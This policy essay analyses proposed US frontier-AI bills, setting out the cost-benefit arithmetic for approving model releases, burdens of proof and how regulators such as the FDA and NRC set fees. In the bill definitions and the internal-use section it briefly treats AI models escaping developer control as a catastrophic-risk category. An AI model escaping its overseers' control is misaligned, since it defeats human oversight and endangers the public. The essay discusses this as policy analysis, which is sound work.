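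Supporters of the standard reply that it works alongside other safeguards, including flight tests and the principle that no single failure should cause a disaster. Since the crashes, Congress has required manufacturers to disclose more about systems that can move an aircraft's controls without the pilot, and told the FAA to check assumptions about how pilots will react. In 2024 the FAA wrote the single-failure principle into the rule, so a manufacturer can't justify a design in which one broken part could destroy the aircraft by estimating that the failure is unlikely.

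## Applying a cost-benefit test to a frontier model

The FRONTIER Act (U.S. House of Representatives, July 2026) would weigh a model's benefits against its risks, much as American law does for pesticides. A developer's safeguards would be acceptable if they ensure that the model's anticipated benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk", considering how likely and how large each is. The June version, *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), had nearly the same definition.

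The July text defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of the following: giving help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

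This definition leaves out a lot of harm. If a model committed 10,000 separate thefts of $200,000 each, the $2 billion loss might not count, because no single theft would come near the $1 billion minimum. Losses in share value don't count either. The bill sets no such minimum for benefits and does not define them. Suppose a model brings $5 billion in benefits, $2 billion in expected catastrophic losses and $4 billion in smaller harms. It would pass the test despite leaving society $1 billion worse off, unless the assessor subtracted the smaller harms from the benefits.

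In the July text, the licensed private assessors (IVOs) apply the test only to very large developers. An IVO must report at least every six months. If it finds the safeguards inadequate, it recommends corrections, the developer has 14 days to describe its response, and the IVO has seven more to judge it. The bill has no penalty for failing the test itself, so a model could fail it and stay on sale. The Commerce Secretary can suspend a model only after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning one that is present or impending.

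It is unclear whether the revised bill keeps the test, because Rep. Trahan's November statement, carried by Targeted News Service, did not include the bill's full text. Hashim and colleagues report that the revised bill has no binding federal safety standards. This could mean that Trahan dropped the test, but it would also fairly describe the July version, in which each IVO proposes its own methods for applying the test.

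### The arithmetic

Let B be the expected benefit of releasing a model, p the probability that it causes a catastrophe despite its safeguards, and L the loss if that happens. The rule is to approve the model if:

B > p × L

Suppose a model would bring $20 billion in benefits in its first year, and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. If the probability of a catastrophe that year is 1%, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model passes the test. If the probability is 3%, the expected loss is $30 billion and the model fails. The break-even probability is 2%, which is the benefits divided by the cost of a catastrophe.

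Present testing can't reliably tell 1% from 3%. If a regulator could release the same model over and over in separate worlds, it would need a little over 500 trials to distinguish the two with a 5% chance of error either way. In practice it has to build the estimate from parts. Analysts might expect 10 groups to try to use the model for a major attack during the year, give each a 20% chance of getting past the safeguards, and give each group that does so a 0.5% chance of succeeding because of the model's help:

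10 × 0.2 × 0.005 = 0.01, or 1%

If each of these figures could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, p could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 8%. The errors would often partly cancel, but even a more reasonable range of about 0.3% to 3.3% includes the break-even point.

Tests mostly help estimate the middle figure, the chance of getting past the safeguards. If testers try 100 times and always fail, the true success rate could be as high as about 3% per attempt. Even at a rate of 0.1%, an attacker who tried 1,000 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Tests of the model's skills can help estimate the last figure, but no test of a model can show how many groups will attempt an attack.

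The regulator can use the rule without knowing p exactly, because the expected loss depends on the average of the plausible values, which can be well above the best guess. Suppose the best guess is 1% and the regulator is 90% confident that p lies between 0.3% and 3.3%. If p follows a lognormal distribution, a common assumption, the average is about 1.3% and the model passes. If the range is instead 0.1% to 10%, with the same best guess, the average is about 2.7% and the model fails. A developer could therefore get a model approved by narrowing the uncertainty about p, without making the model safer.

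### How strong the evidence should be

A regulator can work out how much evidence to demand from the costs of wrongful approval and wrongful refusal. Suppose the $20 billion model is either fairly safe, with p at 1%, or very dangerous, with p at 30%. Refusing the safe version would forgo a net benefit of $10 billion. Approving the dangerous one would bring an expected loss of $300 billion and a benefit of $20 billion, for a net harm of $280 billion. The regulator should approve the model only if:

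chance that it is dangerous < 10 ÷ (10 + 280) ≈ 3.4%

How accurate a test must be depends on how likely the regulator already thought it was that the model was dangerous. Suppose a test clears 90% of safe models. If the regulator thought the safe and dangerous versions equally likely, a pass would justify approval only if the test cleared no more than about 3% of dangerous models. If the regulator thought the chance of danger was only 10%, a pass would justify approval even if the test cleared up to 29% of dangerous models. If the dangerous version had a p of only 3%, both errors would cost $10 billion, and the regulator should approve whenever the model was more likely safe than not.

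Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat applied this reasoning to drug trials in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019). By custom, a trial's design gives an ineffective drug at most a 2.5% chance of passing, whatever the disease. The researchers asked what that chance should be for each of 25 of the deadliest diseases in the United States.

They assumed that a drug was equally likely to work or not before the trial. They counted the harm of approving an ineffective drug as the side effects its patients would suffer, and the harm of refusing an effective one as the death and disability it would have prevented, which they estimated from national data on the burden of each disease. They then looked for the trial size and passing score that together minimized expected harm, including harm to people in the trial.

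The usual error rate of 2.5% was far too strict for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and had no good treatment. The best rate for that disease was between 23.9% and 27.8%. For prostate cancer, which many patients live with for years, the best rate was between 1.2% and 1.5%, so the usual rate was somewhat too lax.

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that half the drugs work. If an easier test attracted weaker applications, that share would fall, and so would the best error rate. The study also treats refusal as final, although a company can often run another trial.

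The method should carry over from drugs to AI better than the numbers do. Health agencies publish data on deaths from pancreatic cancer, but no comparable data exist for catastrophes caused by AI. A drug regulator also makes many decisions with limited stakes, so its mistakes partly average out, but a single mistake about a frontier model could outweigh the benefits of every earlier correct decision.

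Still, a fixed error rate for all AI models would have the same defect the study found in drug trials. If the worst plausible accident would cost $2 billion, the $20 billion model would pass even if p were 30%, so testing p within that range could not change the decision. A model that might help someone start a pandemic would need far stronger evidence.

### Whose benefits count

The July text does not specify whose benefits an assessor should count. Suppose $12 billion of the $20 billion is profit the developer takes from its competitors. Society does not gain from this transfer, so B is $8 billion. The break-even probability then drops to 0.8%, and the model fails the test even if p is 1%.

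Even real benefits can go mostly to the developer while other people bear the risk. A company with $100 billion in assets can lose at most a tenth of a $1 trillion catastrophe. If p is 3%, its expected loss is no more than $3 billion, so the company can expect to gain from a release that is a bad bet for everybody else. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, but no company can pay damages beyond what it owns or has insured. An assessor could address this by applying the test a second time and counting only the benefits and losses of people outside the company.

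### When the harm is permanent

The regulator has a reason to wait when more evidence is coming, because a delay usually postpones benefits, while some catastrophes can never be undone. Suppose it thinks p is equally likely to be 1% or 3%, so that the expected net benefit of approving the model immediately is zero. If six months of study would show which figure is correct, there is a 50% chance that the regulator could then approve the model, for a net benefit of $5 billion over the rest of the year. Waiting is therefore worth $2.5 billion on average, less the cost of the study.

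At $10 million per life, roughly the figure American agencies use, human extinction would be a loss of $80 quadrillion for the 8 billion people alive now, even without counting future generations. A model with $20 billion in benefits would pass only if its chance of causing extinction were less than 1 in 4 million, which no existing test could show. A regulator who used this figure would have to refuse any model for which extinction was a serious possibility, but leaving extinction out would ignore the largest risk. The July text does not resolve this problem. It classes both extinction and an accident that injures 51 people as catastrophic, and the assessor must decide how to measure their magnitude.

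### When a rival will release anyway

Developers often argue that refusing their model achieves little if a competitor will release a similar one, and they are sometimes right. Suppose an American model has a p of 3% and would fail the test on its own. A foreign rival then releases an equally capable model with the same p. Attackers can already use the foreign model, so adding the American one might raise the total risk only to 3.5%. The extra 0.5 percentage points add $5 billion in expected losses. The American model also adds less benefit, because people could use the foreign one instead, but it passes if that added benefit is still $8 billion.

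The argument that a rival will release a similar model anyway fails if two American developers make it about each other. If the regulator accepted it, it would approve both models when it could have refused both. It should therefore count only the rival releases it cannot stop.

The July text is ambiguous about whether a model's risks count when another model already poses them. It excludes risks from information only if people can get that information from a source "other than a foundation model", so a developer could not excuse its model by pointing to another model's answers. But the weapons clause covers only help "that is not publicly available", and a developer could argue that a rival model anyone can download has already made the help public.

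### Small improvements

A new model may be only slightly better than those already on sale. If users could get $19 billion of its $20 billion in benefits from an existing model, the new one adds only $1 billion. It should then pass only if it adds less than 0.1 percentage points to the risk. Comparing its total benefits with its added risk would greatly overstate the case for approval, and comparing its added benefits with its total risk would greatly understate it. The July definition refers to "the model's anticipated benefits", which seems to mean total benefits, and gives no baseline.

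If risk is measured only against the latest model, many small increases can add up to a large one that nobody would have approved at once. If each of 20 successive models adds 0.1 points, the last is 2 points riskier than the model before the first. An assessor could check for this by also comparing each model with a fixed, older one.

### Use inside the company

A developer can use a model for its own research without selling it. The July text covers such internal use. Its benefit test applies to models "made available or used" in commerce, IVOs must assess internal use, and the Commerce Secretary can suspend that use. The SAFE AI Act's tests would also cover internal use, while the MONITOR Act's approval requirement applies to release.

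Blocking a release may remove less risk if the developer keeps using the model internally. Suppose p is 3% if the developer sells the model and 1% if it only uses the model internally, where thieves could still steal the weights or the model could escape. Blocking the release then reduces the expected loss by $20 billion, not $30 billion, so it is no longer clearly better than allowing the release. Internal use would need a separate test. If it were worth $2 billion, it would fail because its expected loss is $10 billion.

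The benefits of internal use are especially hard to value because much of that use goes toward building the next model. An assessor who counts faster development of the next model as a benefit should also count the danger that model adds.

### A fixed ceiling instead

A regulator could avoid much of this by capping p and ignoring benefits, as the law does for reactors up to the required level of protection. It might, for instance, refuse any model with more than a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a year.

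A ceiling on risk needs fewer estimates than a cost-benefit test. It doesn't require an estimate of benefits, which is the one developers can most easily inflate, since forecasts of a new model's economic effects are largely guesswork and the developer will usually write them. A ceiling also protects people who get little from the model and never agreed to the risk. It can also limit the total risk from all models, which a cost-benefit test does not do. If 20 models each passed the test with an independent 1% risk of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 18%. A government willing to accept a total risk of 1% a year could divide it among the 15 or so models it expected that year, allowing each about 0.07%.

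Supporters of cost-benefit tests reply that a ceiling still requires an estimate of p, which is the hardest part, and that a lower limit is harder to verify than a higher one. If regulators could run independent trials, they would need about 3,000 without a failure to be 95% confident that p was below 0.1%. A ceiling can also give odd results. A 0.1% ceiling would block a model with $500 billion in benefits and a p of 0.2%, whose expected loss is only $2 billion, but allow one with $500 million in benefits and a p of 0.09%, whose expected loss is $900 million. Whoever sets the ceiling also has to decide how much benefit to give up for safety, but does so without stating it.

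I think the regulator should combine a ceiling with a cost-benefit test. It would first refuse any model above the ceiling, and then refuse any model below it whose benefits did not justify the remaining risk. The ceiling would have to be high enough for tests to have some chance of showing that a model was under it. This approach would still block the $500 billion model, which is a real drawback, but if the regulator allowed exceptions for very large benefits, every developer would soon forecast them.

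### Who has to prove it

The result of either test will often depend on who has the burden of proof. In the $20 billion example, the evidence put p between 0.3% and 3.3%. Neither the developer nor the government could prove from this whether p was above or below 2%, so the developer would lose if it had the burden of proof and win if the government had it.

| Proposal | Who must act or prove what | If the evidence is inconclusive |
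|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | The developer needs approval before release | The model probably stays off the market |
| SAFE AI Act draft | The model must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can also block it | Depends on what the standards require |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | The Secretary must find an imminent catastrophic risk | The Secretary can suspend the model briefly, then must justify the order |
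| Anthropic draft, October | The Commerce Department must persuade a court | The model stays on sale |

Anthropic's draft, which Politico published on 16 October, puts the heaviest burden on the government. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the danger would have to be foreseeable and imminent, exceed the same limits of 50 casualties or $1 billion, and come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court, and no other agency or official could suspend the model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that the court would decide "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators. The department's case would have to stand separately from anything an evaluator had reported.

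The court would also have to consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model on sale. The court would already have found an imminent catastrophe by then, but that finding only establishes that the harm would pass a minimum. Without an instruction to weigh the size of the harm, a judge might treat a danger to 60 people much like a danger to 60,000.

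The standard of proof could matter even more. American civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely true than not. In the earlier example, where the model was either fairly safe or very dangerous, the regulator should refuse it if the chance of danger was above 3.4%. If the chance was 20% based on the evidence, leaving the model on sale would have an expected net cost of $48 billion, but a court that required a chance of danger above 50% would have to allow it.

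Anthropic has a reasonable argument for involving a court. The government restricted Fable and Mythos in June based on what Londoño describes as verbal evidence, with no report of an expert-led evaluation. A judge would at least have required the officials to explain themselves. Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote the draft to protect itself after a capricious administration targeted it. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws and suggested that future proposals would deal with some of the other complaints.

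The July FRONTIER text also requires the government to justify a suspension, but lets it act first. The Secretary can issue a provisional order after only a preliminary determination, and in an emergency can do so without warning the developer. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days to hold it and decide. At the hearing, the Secretary must support the order with "adequate evidence," a phrase the bill does not define. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most, so if both sides use all their time, the Secretary has five days left to issue a final order. A final order lasts 90 days and can be renewed on new findings.

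A court could overturn the final order only if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Judges would therefore check whether the Secretary had reasoned properly, without deciding for themselves how dangerous the model was. The bill also makes this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. If that risk was a substantial part of their reason for restricting a model, they could not use export controls to avoid the hearing.

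Acting first is valuable when the possible loss is large. If benefits and risks are spread evenly over the year, suspending the fairly safe version of the $20 billion model for 45 days would cost about $1.2 billion in net benefits, while leaving the very dangerous version on sale for the same period would cost about $35 billion. A provisional order would therefore be worthwhile even if the model had only about a 4% chance of being the dangerous version.

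The burden of proof also affects what developers try to find out. A company that has to prove its model is safe will look for evidence, although it may prefer tests it expects to pass, while one that can sell until the government proves danger has less reason to run a test that might reveal a serious problem. The July text partly compensates for this weaker incentive by giving IVOs access to a very large developer's records, staff and systems, and by requiring the IVOs to tell the Secretary within 72 hours if they find inadequate safeguards and an imminent catastrophic risk.

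A government that has to prove danger also needs a clear definition of it. The Institute for Security and Technology complained that the proposed framework for mandatory CAISI evaluation never defined "severe risk", although its evaluation, whistleblower and liability provisions all relied on the term. Under a licensing law, officials could deal with a vague term by asking the developer for more evidence. If they had to prove the danger themselves, the developer could argue in every case that its model did not meet the definition.

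## How regulators calculate fees

Regulators fund safety reviews in four main ways: they divide a yearly revenue target among companies, bill applicants by the hour, charge fixed fees that often depend on size, or rely on taxes. The American rates below are for fiscal 2026, which ended on 30 September 2026, or fiscal 2027, which began the next day.

### Drugs: a revenue target divided among companies

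Congress first allowed the FDA to charge drug companies for reviews in 1992, through the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA). Each year the FDA works out how much the industry as a whole must pay, then divides the total among new applications and approved products. The calculation in the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Rates for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) starts from a base of $1,434.38 million. The FDA raises this for inflation, using the growth in its pay per employee (5.45% a year) and in Washington-area prices (4.32%). It weights each by its share of the cost of reviewing drugs:

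0.63 × 5.45% + 0.37 × 4.32% ≈ 5.03%

It then makes several smaller adjustments that the statute specifies.

| Step | Fiscal 2026, in millions |
|---|---|
| Base amount | $1,434.38 |
| Inflation | + $72.17 |
| Hiring and keeping staff | + $4.00 |
| Change in workload | $0 |
| Extra positions promised to the industry | + $4.86 |
| Top-up of the reserve | $0 |
| Other direct costs | + $40.63 |
| Total to collect | $1,556.04 |

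Neither the workload adjustment nor the reserve adjustment raised the total. The FDA forecast 140 new applications and about 4,850 meetings with companies, and decided that the expected fees would cover the staff it needed. The law also requires the FDA to hold a reserve of at least 10 weeks' spending, and to cut fees if the reserve exceeds 14 weeks' spending. The agency expected to have 10.28 weeks' worth.

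Most of the increases carry over into later years. *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, gives the base for fiscal 2027 as $1,515.41 million. This equals the fiscal 2026 total minus the $40.63 million in other direct costs.

By law, application fees must supply 20% of the total, and annual "program fees" on approved products must supply the other 80%:

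Application fee: $311.2 million ÷ 66.469 applications = $4,682,003

Program fee: $1,244.8 million ÷ 2,815 products = $442,213

The 66.469 is the average annual number of paid applications over ten years, counting an application that needs no clinical data as half. A long average keeps the fee stable, but it can be badly out of date. Companies paid for only 53.4 applications in fiscal 2024. If they paid for the same number in fiscal 2026, application fees would bring in about $250 million, $61 million less than planned. The FDA draws 80% of the money from approved products, whose number changes much more slowly, and this protects its budget in a year with few applications.

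For fiscal 2027, the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments* page lists an application fee of $4,600,753 with clinical data, half that without, and a program fee of $416,857 for each approved product. Both fees fell from the previous year, which is unusual. Lachman Consultants' *PDUFA User Fees Announced for 2027* (2026) suggests that staff cuts or a recovery in paying applications may be the reason. Application fees still supply 20% of fee revenue and program fees 80%, so the larger fall in the program fee means the FDA expected the number of paying products to grow about 4% more than the ten-year average number of applications.

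A company that applies in fiscal 2027 to sell a new drug in two strengths would pay $4,600,753 when it submits the application. After approval, each strength counts as a separate product, so the company would owe 2 × $416,857 = $833,714 a year in program fees. Over ten years at that rate, program fees would total $8.3 million, nearly twice the application fee. An application can't incur more than five program fees a year, and the company stops owing the fee for a product once the FDA lists an equivalent one, such as a generic copy.

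All drug applicants who submit clinical data pay the same fee, however long the review takes. The fee does not reflect the cost of reviewing a particular drug, and much of the money pays for other work, such as advising companies during trials and monitoring drugs after approval.

The FDA bases one fee on the extra cost of a faster review. It awards vouchers for developing certain treatments, including some for tropical diseases and rare childhood diseases, and the holder can use a voucher to get a priority review of another drug. According to FDA (2025), the holder pays an extra fee equal to the difference between the average costs of a priority and a non-priority review in the previous year.

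### What the drug industry gets in return

The FDA promises the industry review times in exchange for the fees. It aims to act on 90% of standard applications for new molecules within 10 months and 90% of priority applications within 6 months. The clock starts after a 60-day check that the application is complete enough to review, so the total wait is about 12 months for a standard application and 8 months for a priority one. The agency also sets goals for how quickly it will meet with companies and answer their questions. If the FDA misses a goal, the applicant isn't entitled to a refund or to approval.

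The FDA negotiates fees and goals together every five years. It drafts them in discussions with the industry and other groups, takes public comments, and sends its recommendations to Congress (HMP Global Learning Network, *FDA Proposes PDUFA VIII and GDUFA IV Changes*). In August 2026 the agency released its proposed commitments for fiscal 2028 to 2032. They keep the current review goals for new drugs (Eglovitch, 2026, *PDUFA VIII*).

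The FDA's authority to collect the fees expires in September 2027, and its *PDUFA VIII* page confirms that it will need new legislation to continue collecting them. These expirations give Congress a regular chance to change the terms. They also put pressure on everyone to agree, because the FDA would lose more than $1 billion a year if the law lapsed.

### Reactors: hourly bills and annual fees

The NRC charges reactor applicants for the hours its staff spend on them. Congress requires it to recover about 100% of its budget from fees, apart from certain excluded activities, so it also charges existing licensees an annual fee for everything the hourly bills don't cover. The NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) sets the standard rate at $337 an hour:

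$788.9 million ÷ (1,582.1 staff × 1,481 hours each) ≈ $337

The formula counts only staff who work directly on the NRC's safety programs. Each spends 1,481 hours a year on that work, excluding leave, training and administration. Salaries and benefits for direct work make up $361.3 million of the $788.9 million, or about $154 an hour. The rest pays for supporting staff, offices, computers, the inspector general and other overhead.

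The rate rose from $318 in fiscal 2025 because of these overheads, even though the costs used to calculate it fell by $26.9 million. The NRC lost about 121 of its direct staff, mostly through resignations, and had to spread rent and other fixed costs over fewer staff hours.

Since October 2025, companies applying to license advanced reactors have paid a reduced rate, now $154. Congress set the formula for it in the ADVANCE Act of 2024. It counts only the salaries and benefits of staff who work directly on reactor safety:

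$282.8 million ÷ (1,236.6 staff × 1,481 hours each) ≈ $154

Taxpayers, rather than existing licensees, make up the difference because Congress excluded the associated overhead, $19.4 million in fiscal 2026, from the costs the NRC must recover.

A real application can show how much the reduced rate is worth. In the NRC's *Kemmerer Power Station Unit 1 Construction Permit Application Review Schedule* (2024), a letter to the reactor company TerraPower, the staff estimated that the review would take 27,000 staff hours and $4 million of contractors' work. At the current rates, the bill would be:

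Standard: 27,000 × $337 + $4 million ≈ $13.1 million

Reduced: 27,000 × $154 + $4 million ≈ $8.2 million

The reduced rate is less than half the standard one, but it cuts the bill by only 38% because the NRC charges for contractors separately. TerraPower's actual bill will differ from both figures. According to the NRC's *Staff's Statement in Support of the Uncontested Hearing* (2025), the NRC finished its safety review in November 2025, nine months ahead of schedule, so most of the work took place before the reduced rate existed. The permit also covers only construction, so TerraPower will need a second review before it can operate the plant.

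Once a reactor is running, its owner pays the annual fee, which was $5,554,000 in fiscal 2026. The NRC starts with the cost of regulating operating reactors, $682.4 million, and subtracts the $158.6 million it expects to bill for specific services. After small adjustments, it divides the resulting $527.6 million equally among 95 reactors. When applicants need less of the staff's time, hourly billings fall and the annual fee goes up unless the NRC also cuts its budget. In fiscal 2026, expected billings for operating reactors fell by $15.5 million, the budget for regulating them rose by $13.5 million, and each reactor's annual fee rose by $235,000.

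Splitting annual fees equally would be very hard on small reactors, so the NRC scales the fee for small modular reactors to the total thermal power at a site. For simple licences to use radioactive materials, it charges a flat fee based on the average time such a review takes, instead of billing by the hour. A company that X-rays welds at up to five sites pays $12,300 to apply, equivalent to about 36 hours of work.

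### A cap on the hourly bill

Under hourly billing, an applicant pays for the work its own case requires but can't know the final price in advance, and the regulator doesn't lose money by working slowly. In response to President Trump's May 2025 order on nuclear regulation, the NRC introduced fixed caps on fees on 1 October 2026. The cap for a construction permit is $18.3 million at the standard rate and $10.0 million for an advanced reactor. The caps for an operating licence are $21.7 million and $10.7 million, respectively. The NRC must set a lower cap for an individual application where it can.

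The NRC can raise a fee cap only for what it calls applicant failure. The failure must be within a diligent applicant's control, must not be caused by the NRC, and must lead to substantial delay or much more work. A government shutdown would not qualify.

Suppose an advanced reactor's construction permit takes 60,000 staff hours and $4 million of contractor work because the staff misjudged a new cooling system. The full bill would be $13.2 million, but the applicant would pay no more than $10.0 million. The NRC has ruled out charging existing licensees for the other $3.2 million, so taxpayers would apparently pay it.

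Several commenters objected that staff might avoid work that could push a review over its cap, and that applicants might have less reason to answer questions promptly. The NRC replied that caps would encourage its reviewers to find the important safety problems early, and that applicants would still want to avoid being found at fault. The caps have been in force for only about two months, so it is too early to tell which side is right. The caps also exclude some costs, including advice before an application and the check on whether the NRC will accept it for review.

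### Fixed prices that depend on size

Some regulators publish a list of fees that rise with the size of the company or the amount it sells. This makes the fees easy to predict, but the regulator has to choose how to measure size.

Under the EU's REACH regulation, a company must register a substance before making or importing a tonne or more of it a year. The fee depends on the quantity. After an increase for inflation in late 2025, a large company that registers alone pays about €2,100 for 1 to 10 tonnes a year and about €40,000 for more than 1,000 tonnes. Each company in a joint registration pays about a quarter less. A medium-sized company gets 35% off, a small one 65% and a micro company, with fewer than 10 employees, 95%.

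A large company registering 1,200 tonnes of a chemical on its own would pay about €40,000, and a micro company €2,000 or less. The volume bands reflect how many people and places the chemical might reach, as well as the company's ability to pay. The European Chemicals Agency checks claims about company size because a large firm could otherwise save tens of thousands of euros by calling itself small.

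The European Medicines Agency has charged fees under a new regulation since January 2025. The regulation sets a fixed amount for each type of procedure, based on estimates of what the work costs the agency and the national regulators who do much of the assessment. A full application for a new medicine costs several hundred thousand euros, and companies also pay an annual fee for each authorised medicine. Smaller companies pay less.

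In the United States, EPA's 2024 fee rule set the price of reviewing a new industrial chemical at $37,000, or $6,480 for a small business. Congress lets EPA recover at most about a quarter of the costs of its main chemical safety work through fees, and taxpayers fund the rest. Pesticide companies pay according to a longer fee list, which gives a price and a target review time for each type of application. An application for a new active ingredient for use on food crops costs more than $1 million, and small businesses can get half or three-quarters off.

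The FDA sets its generic drug and medical device fees to meet a revenue target, and charges smaller companies less. RAPS lists a fiscal 2027 fee of $636,732 for a full device application, or $159,183 for a small business. Generic drug companies pay $375,684 per application, plus annual fees for their factories and an annual fee based on how many approved generics they have. That last fee is $192,729 for a company with up to 5 approvals, $770,916 for 6 to 19, and $1,927,291 for 20 or more.

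Suppose a company with three approved generics applies for a fourth and makes its tablets in one American factory, for which it pays $230,033. Its bill for fiscal 2027 is:

$375,684 + $230,033 + $192,729 = $798,446

A company in the top group with the same factory and application would pay $2,533,008. When a company goes from 19 approved generics to 20, this adds nearly $1.2 million to its annual fees, although the FDA's work barely changes.

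When a regulator divides a revenue target among fee payers, a company's bill can also change sharply for reasons outside its control. The annual fee for a factory that makes certain nonprescription drugs rose from $19,188 in fiscal 2026 to $47,891 in fiscal 2027, while the program's base revenue rose by only 11.5%.

### Aircraft: taxes in America, fees in Europe

An American manufacturer pays the FAA no fee to certify a new airliner. Congress funds the agency, mostly from aviation taxes such as the 7.5% tax on domestic tickets. Most of the money goes to air traffic control and airports, and only a tiny part goes to certification.

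The FAA told Congress that its staff had spent 110,000 hours certifying the 737 MAX. At the NRC's standard rate, that would have cost Boeing:

110,000 × $337 ≈ $37 million

The FAA lets employees of large manufacturers make many of the checks on its behalf, and the manufacturers pay their salaries. Boeing therefore bore some of the cost of reviewing the 737 MAX. This arrangement saves public money, but it meant that Boeing employees did part of the regulator's work.

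The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) charges for the same kind of review. The fee depends on the aircraft's type and weight, and exceeds €1 million per year of review for the largest airliners. A five-year review at €1.5 million a year would cost €7.5 million. Holders of existing certificates also pay annual fees. The EU budget supports work that has no single customer, such as writing safety rules.

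Neither arrangement makes certification cheap for the manufacturer, because developing an airliner costs billions of dollars and even a $37 million fee would add little to that. A startup developing an electric air taxi might not be able to afford the same fee.

### Waivers and refunds

Most fee systems charge small companies less, and many of them exempt products that society wants but that may not earn much. Refunds for slow decisions are much rarer.

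| Program | Relief for small companies | Relief for particular products | If the regulator is late |
|---|---|---|---|
| US drugs | No fee for a first application | No application fee for rare-disease drugs | No refund |
| US high-risk devices | 75% off; first application free for the smallest | No fee for devices meant only for children | No refund |
| US nuclear licences | Annual fee of $1,100 or $5,800 for small users of radioactive materials | No fees for most nonprofit universities | Hourly billing would stop at a planned deadline |
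| US new chemicals | About 82% off | None in general | Full refund, unless the company caused the delay |
| EU chemical registration | 35% to 95% off | No fee for 1 to 10 tonnes with full basic safety data | The company can usually start after three weeks if the agency has not objected |

For drug fees, a small business has fewer than 500 employees, including those of affiliates, and no approved drug on the market. The FDA can also waive or reduce fees to protect public health, or when a fee would be a significant barrier to innovation. The rare-disease exemption does not apply if the application also covers a common disease.

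The FDA refunds 75% of the fee if it refuses to accept an application for review or if the company withdraws the application before the FDA accepts it. In fiscal 2027 the company would get back about $3.45 million and lose $1.15 million. If the FDA reviews an application and turns it down, the company can submit it again without paying a second fee.

When a regulator has a revenue target, other companies cover the fees it waives. The FDA expected to excuse 156 of 2,971 program fees in fiscal 2026, which raised each remaining fee from about $419,000 to $442,000. Taxpayers cover fee relief at the NRC because Congress lets the agency exclude it from the costs it must recover. In fiscal 2026, this relief came to $10.4 million for small businesses and other small organizations and $13.7 million for nonprofit educational institutions.

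EU rules from 2005 let small and medium-sized medicine companies delay paying the application fee until the end of the review. Companies that had followed the European Medicines Agency's scientific advice and were still refused owed no fee. This waiver protects a company with one product from paying a large fee in the year its product is refused. It also gives the regulator a financial reason to approve, unless someone else replaces the lost fee.

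The refund rule for American chemicals has less effect than it appears to. EPA rarely meets its 90-day deadline, but companies often agree to suspend the review while they supply more information or negotiate conditions. A suspended review does not count as late, so EPA keeps the fee. A company that refuses to suspend risks a stricter decision based on the evidence EPA already has.

The NRC's approach would be harder to avoid. The agency plans to set fixed deadlines in a later rule and stop charging when one passes, even if the bill is still below the cap, unless the applicant caused the delay. After it stopped charging, it would still have to finish the review.

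### The line between a fee and a tax

American agencies get their general authority to charge fees from the Independent Offices Appropriation Act of 1952, which lets an agency charge an identifiable recipient for a service or thing of value it provides. The fee must be fair, and the agency must consider the government's costs, the value to the recipient and the public interest. Only Congress can levy a tax or authorize an agency to levy one.

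The Supreme Court distinguished fees from taxes in *National Cable Television Association v. United States* (1974). The Federal Communications Commission had charged every cable television system 30 cents per subscriber each year to recover the full cost of regulating the industry, whether or not the system had asked the commission for anything. The Court reasoned that a fee normally pays for a benefit someone has sought, such as a licence, and that much of the commission's work protected the public. Charging cable companies for that work would come close to taxing them. To avoid that problem, the Court narrowly interpreted the 1952 law that authorised agency fees and told the commission to base its fee on the value the companies received.

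On the same day, in *Federal Power Commission v. New England Power*, the Court rejected yearly charges that the commission had spread across all the electricity and gas companies it regulated. An agency could charge a company for handling its application, but it couldn't use the 1952 law to bill a whole industry for being regulated.

Under these rulings, fees can also cover the parts of a review that benefit the public. In 1979 a federal appeals court upheld the NRC's licensing fees in *Mississippi Power & Light v. NRC*. Safety reviews protect the public, but a utility can't build or run a reactor without one, so the NRC could charge the utility for the full cost of the review.

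The White House budget office turned these principles into instructions for agencies in its Circular A-25. An agency that provides a special benefit, such as a licence, should normally recover its full cost, including overhead, even if the public also benefits. It should not charge when it can't readily identify who benefits and the service mainly helps the public. The NRC follows the circular by including rent, computers and support staff in its $337 rate.

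The NRC can bill TerraPower by the hour under the 1952 law because TerraPower asked for a permit. The NRC's annual fees also pay for research and writing rules, which no single licensee requested, so Congress had to authorize them in a separate statute. Congress first required the NRC to recover 33% of its budget in fiscal 1987, raised this to at least 45% for the next two years, and has required close to 100%, with some exclusions, for most of the time since fiscal 1991.

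Congress has wide freedom to authorize such charges. In *Skinner v. Mid-America Pipeline* (1989), the Supreme Court upheld a law that made pipeline companies pay for the federal pipeline safety program. It held that even if the charge was a tax, Congress could let the Transportation Department set the amounts, provided the statute gave enough guidance. The drug program fees are similarly secure legally because Congress wrote the revenue formula and the 20/80 split into the law. The FAA has no comparable authority to charge for certifying American aircraft, and Congress has repeatedly barred it from introducing new user fees without specific approval.

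An agency that relies only on the 1952 law also has little financial reason to charge, since the money normally goes to the Treasury. It needs Congress's permission to keep the fees and spend them on more reviewers. A regulator of frontier AI would face the same limits. It could bill a developer for reviewing a model the developer submitted, but it would need a new statute to charge every large AI company a share of the regulator's running costs.

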